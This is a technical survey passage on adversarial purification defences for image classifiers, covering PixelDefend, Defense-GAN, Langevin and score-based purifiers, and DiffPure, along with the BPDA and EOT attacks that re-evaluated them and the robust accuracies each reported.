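On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues let the purifier change each value by up to 16 levels, twice the usual perturbation budget. Finding the most probable image within that range is intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimiser mostly ended at images less probable than its starting points. PixelDefend instead goes through the values in order, without revising earlier choices. For each value, it computes the probabilities of all 256 levels given the values already purified, then picks the most probable level within 16 of the original. It processed 3.6 images per second on one graphics processor.

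PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack tried at a budget of 8 levels, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. The paper's headline figure of 70% is for a version that also used adversarial training with a single-step attack. All these attacks targeted the classifier alone, as in the original tests of the guided denoiser.

Song and colleagues gave three reasons to expect attacks on the whole system to fail. First, they had tried one that wrote out the entire purification as a single very deep network, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It also took about 10 hours for 100 images. Second, they argued that PixelCNN's probability is hard to optimise by gradient descent. Third, they argued that the same perturbation is unlikely to fool both the classifier and PixelCNN, because the two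 are trained separately. Only the first reason bears directly on the defence, because an attacker just needs an input that the greedy search turns into a misclassified image. That input does not have to be probable, since the purifier itself searches for a probable image.

### Defense-GAN: a search among a generator's outputs

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the input with an image made by the generator $G$ of a generative adversarial network. The generator turns a short list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. Defense-GAN looks for the code whose image is nearest the input, by taking $L$ steps of gradient descent,

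$$z_{l+1} = z_l - \eta_l \nabla_z \|G(z_l) - x\|_2^2,$$

from each of $R$ random starting codes. It keeps the closest image it finds and gives that to the classifier. APE-GAN's generator takes the adversarial image as its input and can pass parts of it through. Defense-GAN can only return something that $G$ is able to draw.

The restarts matter because the search often gets stuck at a poor match. With 100 steps, one classifier's accuracy on clean MNIST digits rose from about 70% with one start to about 98% with ten.

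An ideal generator could produce every natural image and nothing else. A real one can't produce some natural images, and when the input is one of these, the search returns the nearest image the generator can produce, which may look like another class. A real generator can also produce some unnatural images, which lets a thorough search reproduce part of the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues saw both effects on MNIST. Raising the number of search steps, $L$, from 25 to 1,600 increased clean accuracy from 92.7% to 99.6%, but accuracy under a black-box attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600. They attributed the fall to adversarial noise that the longer search retained, and warned that the defence would perform worse on both clean and adversarial images if the generator was badly trained. They tested the defence on greyscale digits and clothing and on small photographs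 of faces, and made no claim about CIFAR-10.

With 200 descent steps and ten restarts, Defense-GAN achieved 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST under attacks described as white-box. To differentiate through the purifier, an attacker has to unroll the descent loop and backpropagate through all $L$ steps. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this becomes prohibitive as $L$ grows, and considered it an advantage of the design.

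### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted for 2018, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN among them. They concluded that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker for reasons unrelated to whether adversarial examples existed. They distinguished three causes:

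- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. PixelDefend's choice of the most probable level is an example: a tiny change to the input usually leaves the choice as it was, so the derivative is zero, and occasionally makes it jump.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from a defence that draws fresh random numbers on each run. The gradient of one run is only a noisy estimate of the direction that works on average.
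- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from long chains of computation. If each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than a billionth of it remains at the end. If each stretches it by 10%, it grows almost 200 million times.

A defender can tell that something is wrong with an attack if a single gradient step works better than many, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or a larger distortion budget doesn't help. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, since it could replace the image with one of another class. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit, yet against Defense-GAN it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues took this to mean that backpropagation through the written-out loop had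 failed.

They also rejected the argument that a defence is more robust because attacking it takes longer. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, they wrote, the fact that an attack on one takes ten times as long does not make it more robust.

### BPDA: a substitute for the purifier's derivative

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with purifiers whose derivative is missing or useless. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

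$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) = J_f(x)^\top \, \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z=f(x)},$$

where $J_f$ is the purifier's Jacobian. The classifier's gradient on the right is easy to compute. BPDA replaces $J_f$ with the Jacobian of a simple function that resembles $f$. With the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, $J_f$ drops out:

$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z=f(x)}.$$

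Each attack step runs the real purifier on the current image $x_i$ to get $z = f(x_i)$, computes the classifier's gradient at $z$, uses that gradient to update $x_i$, and projects the result back into the perturbation budget. This takes one purification and one backward pass through the classifier, however many steps the purifier itself takes. The forward pass must use the real purifier, because when Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack was completely ineffective.

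Suppose a purifier rounds one pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.02, the classifier errs above 0.55, and the attacker can change the value by up to 0.06. At $x = 0.50$, a tiny change to $x$ still gives 0.50, so the purifier's derivative is zero and PGD doesn't move. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at 0.50, which points upwards, and steps to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. The real purifier returns 0.56 and the classifier errs.

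The identity works here because the purifier never moves its input far. Let $\eta$ be the largest distance between any $x$ and $f(x)$. For a perturbation $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \delta + \big[f(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\big] - \big[f(x) - x\big],$$

and each bracket has length at most $\eta$. The change in the output therefore differs from $\delta$ by at most $2\eta$. When $2\eta$ is small compared with the perturbation, most of the perturbation must come through, whatever the derivative at any single point. For the rounding purifier $\eta$ is 0.01, so at least two thirds of a perturbation of 0.06 survives.

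A purifier that deletes perturbations fails this condition, so approximating its derivative by the identity can mislead an attack. Suppose inputs consist of two numbers, and the second is zero in all natural data. A purifier that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero leaves natural inputs unchanged. Suppose also that the classifier's gradient is $(0.1, 1)$, much steeper in the second number. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attack that uses the identity produces a perturbation of about $(0.05, 0.50)$, and only the 0.05 survives purification. The true gradient of the whole system is $(0.1, 0)$, so an attack that follows it changes the first number by the full 0.5. If a change of 0.2 in the first number is enough to make the classifier err, the system looks robust under BPDA even though an attack with the true gradient succeeds.

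PixelDefend may change a pixel value by 16 levels when the attacker can change it by only 8, so the bound doesn't cover PixelDefend. BPDA can still succeed without that guarantee, because the approximate gradient only has to point roughly the right way on average over many steps. But when a purifier alters images substantially, a failed BPDA attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### EOT: averaging over the purifier's randomness

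For a random purifier, write $f_r$ for the run with random numbers $r$. The attacker doesn't know which $r$ the defender will draw, so the useful perturbation is one that works on average. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, maximises the expected loss. If the distribution of $r$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(g(f_r(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(g(f_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(g(f_{r_j}(x)), y).$$

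At every attack step, the attacker runs the purifier $N$ times with fresh random numbers, computes a gradient for each run and steps along the average gradient.

Averaging the gradient over more runs makes it more reliable. If the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 but varies between runs following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, a single run gives the right sign 58% of the time. An average of 25 runs gives it 84% of the time, and an average of 100 runs 98%. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs $N$, while the computation grows in proportion to $N$. Randomness therefore increases the computation an attack needs, and an attack that uses too few runs makes the defence look better than it is.

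Attackers often need both techniques. If a purifier is random and has no usable derivative, they run it $N$ times, average the classifier's gradients at the $N$ outputs, and use that average to update the input.

### The attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy under PixelDefend to 9% at a budget of 0.031 (8 levels), compared with the claimed 46%. The attack didn't need gradients through PixelCNN, so it avoided both the vanishing gradients and the ten-hour computation. They used a newer version of the model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available. They also combined PixelDefend with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and found the combination no more robust than the adversarially trained classifier alone.

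Defense-GAN held out better, for a reason its design hadn't intended. Athalye and colleagues first asked whether a perfect version would be secure, one that always returned the generator's nearest image. They searched directly among the generator's outputs:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier errs. A perfect search would leave any image of the form $G(z)$ unchanged, so there was no descent loop to differentiate. This technique, called reparameterisation, is their remedy for vanishing and exploding gradients. It succeeded for every image. The average distortion was 0.0027 on the paper's scale, which divides the Euclidean length by the number of pixels, against 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. For a 784-pixel digit these are lengths of about 2.1 and 1.45.

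The manifold argument fails here in the way expected from the flat example. Adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs, so a purifier that projects perfectly onto those outputs would preserve them.

But the same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its gradient descent is imperfect, so even when the generator could produce the attacker's image exactly, the search often settled on a different one. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the actual search with BPDA and lowered accuracy on MNIST to 55%, with a maximum distortion of 0.0051, or a length of about 4.0. (The paper gives the attack's success rate as 45% in one place and 50% in another.) Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke just partially.

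The remaining 55% is hard to attribute to the generative model, since the model alone offered no protection against an attack restricted to its outputs. The figure may partly reflect a weakness of the attack. Defense-GAN redraws the whole image, so the identity function is a questionable approximation of it, and the 55% is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Langevin dynamics: purifying by sampling

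PixelDefend and Defense-GAN look for one best image. Langevin dynamics instead wanders at random among probable images. Each step moves the image a little along the score, towards higher probability, and adds a little Gaussian noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla \log p(x_k) + \tau\, \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the step size. The noise keeps the image from climbing to the nearest peak of $p$ and staying there. If the steps are small enough, the image eventually becomes a random sample from $p$ that no longer depends on the starting image.

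Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, built a purifier on this property. They represent $p$ with an energy-based model, $p(x) = e^{-U(x)}/Z$, where a network computes the energy $U$ and the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z$ can't be computed for images, but the gradient $\nabla \log p = -\nabla U$ doesn't depend on it. A chain that runs long enough erases everything about the starting image, including both the perturbation and the class. The purifier therefore relies on the chain losing fine detail first and staying for a long time among images that resemble the original.

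Hill and colleagues chose 1,500 steps. Robustness was almost absent at 100 steps or fewer and stopped rising beyond about 2,000. Clean accuracy was 84.12% with 1,500 steps, compared with 95.30% for the classifier alone.

The long run works only if the model stays accurate throughout. Energy-based models usually produce realistic images after short runs but garish, oversaturated ones after long runs, because training never corrects the later steps. Hill and colleagues avoided this by changing the optimiser partway through training. With the usual training, their purifier couldn't keep clean accuracy high, and robust accuracy fell with it. They also ran two earlier energy-based models for 1,500 steps each. Under an attack on the classifier alone, accuracy was 37.5% and 23.8% with those models, compared with 78.91% with the new one.

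To attack the whole system, Hill and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT. They purified the image $H$ times, giving $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_H$, and stepped along

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_{\hat{x}_h} L\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} g(\hat{x}_j),\; y\Big).$$

This version averages the classifier's scores before computing the loss, because the defence also classifies inputs by average score. With 15 purifications per step, 50 steps and five restarts, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.90%. In the same comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 45.8%, and the best adversarially trained network scored 62.5%. One pass of the attack over the test set took two and a half days on four GPUs.

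The scoring rule contributed to this figure. Near a decision boundary, a random purifier sometimes gives the wrong label by chance, and an attacker who tries many times will eventually see this happen. Hill and colleagues argued that one cannot judge the perturbation from such an error, and counted an attack as successful only if the average over 150 purifications was wrong. The argument holds for a defender who actually averages 150 runs. At 1,500 steps each, that requires 225,000 evaluations of the energy model's gradient per image.

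A more serious doubt about the 54.90% is that it depends on a gradient approximation whose quality nobody had measured. Hill and colleagues didn't differentiate through the 1,500 Langevin steps and used the identity as the purifier's derivative instead. They considered this reasonable because the purifier preserves the main features of an image, but the identity proved a poor substitute on later diffusion purifiers. The estimate was still careful by the standards of 2020.

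### Fewer steps with a learned score

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, cut the number of steps to about ten. An energy-based model learns $U$ and provides the score only as a by-product, so a small error in $U$ can mean a large error in its gradient. Yoon and colleagues trained a network $s_\theta$ to give the score directly, by denoising images with many different levels of Gaussian noise. Their purifier, called adaptive denoising purification or ADP, follows the score without adding noise at every step:

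$$x_0 = x + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s_\theta(x_{t-1}).$$

The defence sets each step size $\alpha$ from how quickly the score changes along its own direction. It runs several times with different noise $\varepsilon$ and averages the resulting class probabilities.

The initial noise was a late addition. Without it, the purifier resisted most attacks but was vulnerable to one that estimated the gradient of the full purification. Yoon and colleagues argued that noise should help because it turns the input into the kind of noisy image the network was trained on, and because it "screens out" a perturbation much smaller than itself.

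The screening argument is weaker than it sounds because the noise doesn't remove the perturbation. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has eight times the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255, but it is spread over all 3,072 directions. The perturbation is seven times the noise's standard deviation along its own direction, so someone who knew that direction could almost always tell the noisy adversarial image from the noisy clean one. Whether the perturbation does harm depends on how the score network treats that direction.

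Dropping the noise from the later steps also has a drawback. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a different purifier, points out that updates without noise can stop wherever the score is zero. Such points include saddle points, where the density has no peak, and false zeros caused by the network's errors in learning the score.

ADP's reported robust accuracy at 8/255 was 69.71%, measured with EOT and the identity version of BPDA. But with a purifier of about ten steps, an attacker can compute the gradients directly instead of approximating them, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also notes. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), the accuracy was 33.7%.

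### Nine defences that compute at test time

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, including ADP, that run an iterative procedure for every input. Two adjust the classifier's internal state and seven alter the input. The table covers those seven except ADP. It gives each defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as first reported and as re-tested, the same classifier's robust accuracy without the defence, and how many times longer the defended system takes to label an image.

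| How the defence changes the input | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes altered copies of the image agree in their outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Restores structure that a self-supervised network expects | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Raises the classifier's loss summed over all ten classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
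| Raises confidence in the classifier's first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Takes one step towards what a discriminator rates as clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |

The largest fall relative to the reported figure came from a change to BPDA. The purifier that makes altered copies agree produces a sequence of intermediate images. Its reported accuracy of 51.02% was measured against a single-step attack on the classifier alone. Identity BPDA would have used the classifier's gradient only at the final image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images as well, which pushes the whole sequence towards a wrong label. With 1,000 iterations, their attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%. They caution that the identity can be a poor approximation of a procedure with many iterations.

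The defence that raises the classifier's confidence in its first guess leaves the label unchanged, apart from numerical errors, even when that label is wrong. Any measured gain can therefore only come from hindering the attack. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, an attack that sees only the final label and uses no gradients or scores. The result was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

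A software default had also inflated some results. Several developers ran AutoAttack on the bare classifier and passed the resulting images through their defence. When AutoAttack fails on an image it returns the original, so with a robust classifier most of the supposed adversarial images were clean. For the defence based on a self-supervised network, this method gave 67.0%. An attack that kept its failed attempts, which had at least raised the loss, gave 63.9%, and attacking the defence itself gave 58.4%. (Croce and colleagues had to run this defence on smaller batches of images than its developers did, which may have weakened it.)

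All nine papers overestimated the robustness of their defences, four of them by more than half. Five of the defences used an adversarially trained classifier; four of these made it less robust, and the fifth did not improve it. The other four used a classifier with little or no robustness of its own, and only ADP raised robustness by more than six percentage points. ADP is therefore the study's strongest case for purification, though its 33.7% is still well below what adversarial training achieved at the time.

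Croce and colleagues thought defences of this kind might still be worthwhile if the defender's extra computation forced the attacker to do even more computation. They recommend comparing every such defence with the same classifier undefended, transferring failed attacks as well as successful ones, and trying several substitutes in BPDA. Where the purifier is differentiable, they advise attacking it with its real gradients. No fixed attack was adequate for all nine defences, and the most effective one varied.

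## DiffPure: adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used such a model to build DiffPure, a purifier that adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image and then removes it with the diffusion model. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than any adversarially trained network in their comparison, but later attacks lowered that figure considerably.

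### The forward process

DiffPure builds on a design known as DDPM, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) described in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. A fixed forward process then takes 1,000 steps to turn an image $x_0$ into noise, and each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise $z_i$:

$$x_i = \sqrt{1-\beta_i}\; x_{i-1} + \sqrt{\beta_i}\; z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

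The constants $\beta_i$ rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. If the values have variance 1 before a step, the shrinking keeps it at 1, because the variance after the step is $(1-\beta_i) + \beta_i = 1$.

There is no need to run the steps one by one. Substituting the first step into the second gives

$$x_2 = \sqrt{(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)}\; x_0 + \sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\beta_1}\; z_1 + \sqrt{\beta_2}\; z_2.$$

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians, so their variances add up to $(1-\beta_2)\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1-(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)$. The same pattern holds after any number of steps. Writing $\alpha_t$ for the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_i)$ up to step $t$,

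$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

At the start, $\alpha$ is 1 and there is no noise. After 1,000 steps, $\alpha$ is about 0.00004 and almost nothing of the image remains.

DiffPure uses a continuous version of this process, with time $t$ running from 0 to 1. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that as the steps become smaller and more numerous, the chain approaches the equation

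$$dx = -\tfrac12 \beta(t)\, x\, dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\, dw,$$

where $dw$ stands for a tiny increment of random noise. The closed form stays the same, with $\alpha(t) = \exp\big(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\big)$.

### Training the network and running the process backwards

To train the model, one takes a natural image, picks a random time $t$, adds the corresponding noise in a single calculation, and asks a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error

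$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2.$$

The best possible prediction is the average of all the noise that could have produced $x_t$. *An explicit formulation of the learned noise predictor* (2025) sets out the proof and the link to the score, which follows from the same argument as Tweedie's formula:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t]}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}.$$

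A network that predicts the noise therefore also estimates the score at every noise level. It estimates the clean image as well, because rearranging the closed form gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a network could just as well learn to predict the clean image directly, but Ho and colleagues got worse samples when they tried this early on.

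Their loss gives less weight to the lowest noise levels than the likelihood bound from which they derived it. They did this so that the network would concentrate on harder denoising tasks, and it improved the generated images. But a purifier works mainly at low noise levels, so a loss that is good for generating images may not be the best one for purification.

The forward equation has an exact reverse, in which time runs from 1 down to 0:

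$$dx = \Big[-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x - \beta(t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x)\Big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

The score is the only unknown in this equation, and the network supplies it. If the score were exact and the steps infinitely small, the reverse process would pass through the same distributions of noisy images as the forward process, in the opposite order, and end with natural images.

In practice a computer takes finite steps, and these can be random or deterministic. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave one formula for both:

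$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z.$$

The network estimates the clean image, and the formula then adds back enough noise for the next lower noise level. Some of this is the noise the network just predicted, and the rest is fresh. One choice of $\sigma_t$ gives DDPM's random sampling. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives deterministic sampling, known as DDIM, in which the same starting noise always leads to the same image.

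Both samplers use the same trained network. The formula also works when the sampler skips steps, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster with a small loss in quality. DDPM needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor to generate 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size, compared with less than a minute for a generative adversarial network.

### The DiffPure algorithm

DiffPure uses publicly available diffusion models without further training. Given an input $x_a$ that may be adversarial and a noise level $t^*$ between 0 and 1, it proceeds as follows:

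1. Draw Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and compute $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon$.
2. Starting from $x(t^*)$, run the reverse equation down to time 0 in steps of 0.001. Each step evaluates the score network once and adds fresh noise.
3. Give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

At $t^* = 0.1$, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, purifying an image takes 100 evaluations of the diffusion network. On one graphics processor, labelling an image took 10.56 seconds with DiffPure, compared with 0.055 seconds without it.

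The procedure resembles *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method that also adds noise to an image and then runs a diffusion model backwards from there. At each step, DiffPure uses a score that matches the image's current noise level, whereas the Langevin purifier of Hill and colleagues, which is based on an energy-based model, uses a single score learnt for clean images throughout.

Nie and colleagues expected the added noise to obscure the perturbation while leaving the larger shapes that determine the class. The reverse process would then restore the natural detail but not the perturbation.

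### How much of the perturbation the noise hides

How far the noise hides a perturbation can be worked out for CIFAR-10. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) lists the settings of the diffusion model that DiffPure uses there: $\beta(t)$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. At $t^* = 0.1$,

$$\int_0^{0.1}\beta(s)\,ds = 0.1 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 19.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1095, \qquad \alpha = e^{-0.1095} \approx 0.896.$$

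DiffPure therefore multiplies the image by $\sqrt{0.896} \approx 0.947$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.104} \approx 0.32$ to every value. The new scale is twice as wide, so the attacker's budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, and multiplying by 0.947 reduces it to 0.059. At any single value, the perturbation is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so the noise appears to hide it well.

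Over the whole image, the noise does not hide the perturbation. A perturbation of 0.059 at each of 3,072 values has a length of about 3.3. The noise along its direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the perturbation stands out by ten standard deviations. An observer who knew the clean image and the perturbation could almost always detect it, as with the initial noise in Yoon and colleagues' purifier. Reducing the ratio of perturbation to noise to 1 would require a $t^*$ of about 0.5. The image would then keep 28% of its contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, which is far too little to recognise most CIFAR-10 photographs.

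The score network has neither the clean image nor the perturbation to compare with, but the perturbation is still present in its input. Whether it survives depends on whether the network treats it as noise or as part of the picture. An example with Gaussian data, which Nie and colleagues used to check their gradients, allows a calculation of what an ideal network would do. If natural images vary along some direction with standard deviation $s$, the average share of a perturbation in that direction that passes through DiffPure is

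$$\frac{\alpha s^2}{\alpha s^2 + 1 - \alpha}.$$

At $t^* = 0.1$ the share is 90% for $s = 1$, 8% for $s = 0.1$ and 0.1% for $s = 0.01$. An ideal diffusion purifier therefore has the same limitation as an ideal one-step denoiser. A real network also makes errors, which an attacker can look for.

### The two theorems

Nie and colleagues supported their design with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 compares the distribution $p_t$ of noised clean images with the distribution $q_t$ of noised adversarial images. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart. It never rises as noise is added:

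$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t - \nabla\log q_t\big\|^2 \;\le\; 0.$$

The right-hand side is a squared distance between the two scores with a minus sign in front, so it can't be positive.

The theorem shows that the divergence falls as noise is added, but not by how much. For one known CIFAR-10 image and a perturbation of the full 8/255 in every pixel value, the noisy clean and perturbed images at $t^* = 0.1$ follow two Gaussians whose centres are about ten standard deviations apart. Their KL divergence is half the square of that distance, or about 52, so they hardly overlap. Over all images the divergence is no larger, and probably smaller because clean images also differ from one another, but the theorem gives no way to calculate how much smaller.

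The proof also doesn't rely on the perturbation being small or adversarial. The theorem holds for any two distributions of images, including photographs of cats and photographs of trucks. Noise makes those harder to tell apart too, which is why $t^*$ can't be large.

Theorem 3.2 addresses this other side of the trade-off by limiting how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean image $x$. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation and $\gamma = \tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$, and suppose that the length of the network's score never exceeds $\tfrac12 C_s$. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

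$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\; C_\rho + \gamma\, C_s, \qquad C_\rho = \sqrt{2d + 4\sqrt{d\log\tfrac1\rho} + 4\log\tfrac1\rho},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

The bound is never below $\|\delta\|$, the distance between the adversarial image and the original, so it can't show that purification brings the image closer to the original. The other two terms grow with $t^*$, so the bound is tightest at $t^* = 0$, where DiffPure leaves the image unchanged.

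The bound is also large. At $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, the perturbation contributes at most 3.5 and the middle term at most 27.5. Even without the third term, the bound permits the purified image to be nine times as far from the original as the adversarial image was. Purified images may well be much closer, since the proof considers only that the score could push the image away. But the theorem supports only the general advice to keep $t^*$ small. Nie and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" between the two effects, which they had to find by experiment.

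### The accuracies reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure as a whole by running AutoAttack with gradients through the entire reverse process. They computed these gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory, and averaged them over 20 random runs at each attack step. AutoAttack has one version for deterministic defences and one for random defences, and they reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. Because the attack took a lot of computation, they used only 512 test images.

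The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra training data. Under the l2 budget, the comparison includes some slightly deeper networks.

| Data, budget and classifier | $t^*$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
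| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 | 0.15 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, DeiT-S | 0.15 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

Nie and colleagues claimed gains of up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (the accuracies in their table differ by 5.40) and 7.68 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure, for the transformer classifier DeiT-S, compares DiffPure's result on the 512 images with a result from another paper that wasn't measured on that sample. When Nie and colleagues re-tested four other ImageNet networks on their sample, each scored between 0.7 and 2.9 points higher than on the full test set, so an easier sample may explain part of the 7.68. The difference of 0.26 points under the l2 budget is far too small to be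 reliable with only 512 images.

They also tested for obfuscated gradients, using some of the checks Athalye and colleagues had recommended. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 85.42% under Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, and 70.64% under AutoAttack. Accuracy should be higher under Square Attack if the gradients are useful. But this result only shows that the gradients were better than random search, and they could still have been too inaccurate to find most of the adversarial examples.

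An attack on only the classifier left DiffPure with 89.58% accuracy, about the same as on clean images. The diffusion model therefore removes ordinary adversarial perturbations almost completely, even though the noise alone doesn't hide them.

BPDA combined with EOT was a weaker attack. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy against it, nearly 11 points more than against AutoAttack with gradients through the reverse process. The comparisons with earlier purifiers rely on this weaker attack alone. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, DiffPure scored 90.63% at detecting eyeglasses under a budget of 16/255, and the best purifier based on a generative adversarial network scored 75.00%. For detecting a smile, the figures were 59.12% and 40.40%, though all the accuracies in this paragraph could be much too high. DiffPure used $t^* = 0.5$ on these portraits, which would ruin most CIFAR-10 images,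 but a face that fills a large photograph remains recognisable under much more noise.

### Attacks that the defence was not trained on

Adversarial training depends on the attacks chosen for training. To test whether DiffPure avoids this, Nie and colleagues used three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier. One was an l2 attack with a budget of 1, twice the usual one. Another was StAdv, a spatial attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure used the same noise level, $t^* = 0.125$, against all three.

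| Defence | Clean images | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 1.0 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on l-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on l2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on spatial attacks | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Best of three methods meant for unseen attacks | 83.2% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 49.6% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

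(The fourth row gives the highest figure in each column, and not all of them belong to the same method.)

Adversarial training is clearly weak in this table, where a network trained on spatial attacks has almost no protection against either of the other two. DiffPure's figures depend on the same gradient computation as the 70.64%, so they are just as likely to be too high. Its training is indeed the same for all attacks, but a user still has to choose $t^*$, and the best value depends on the attack.

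### Noise level and sampler

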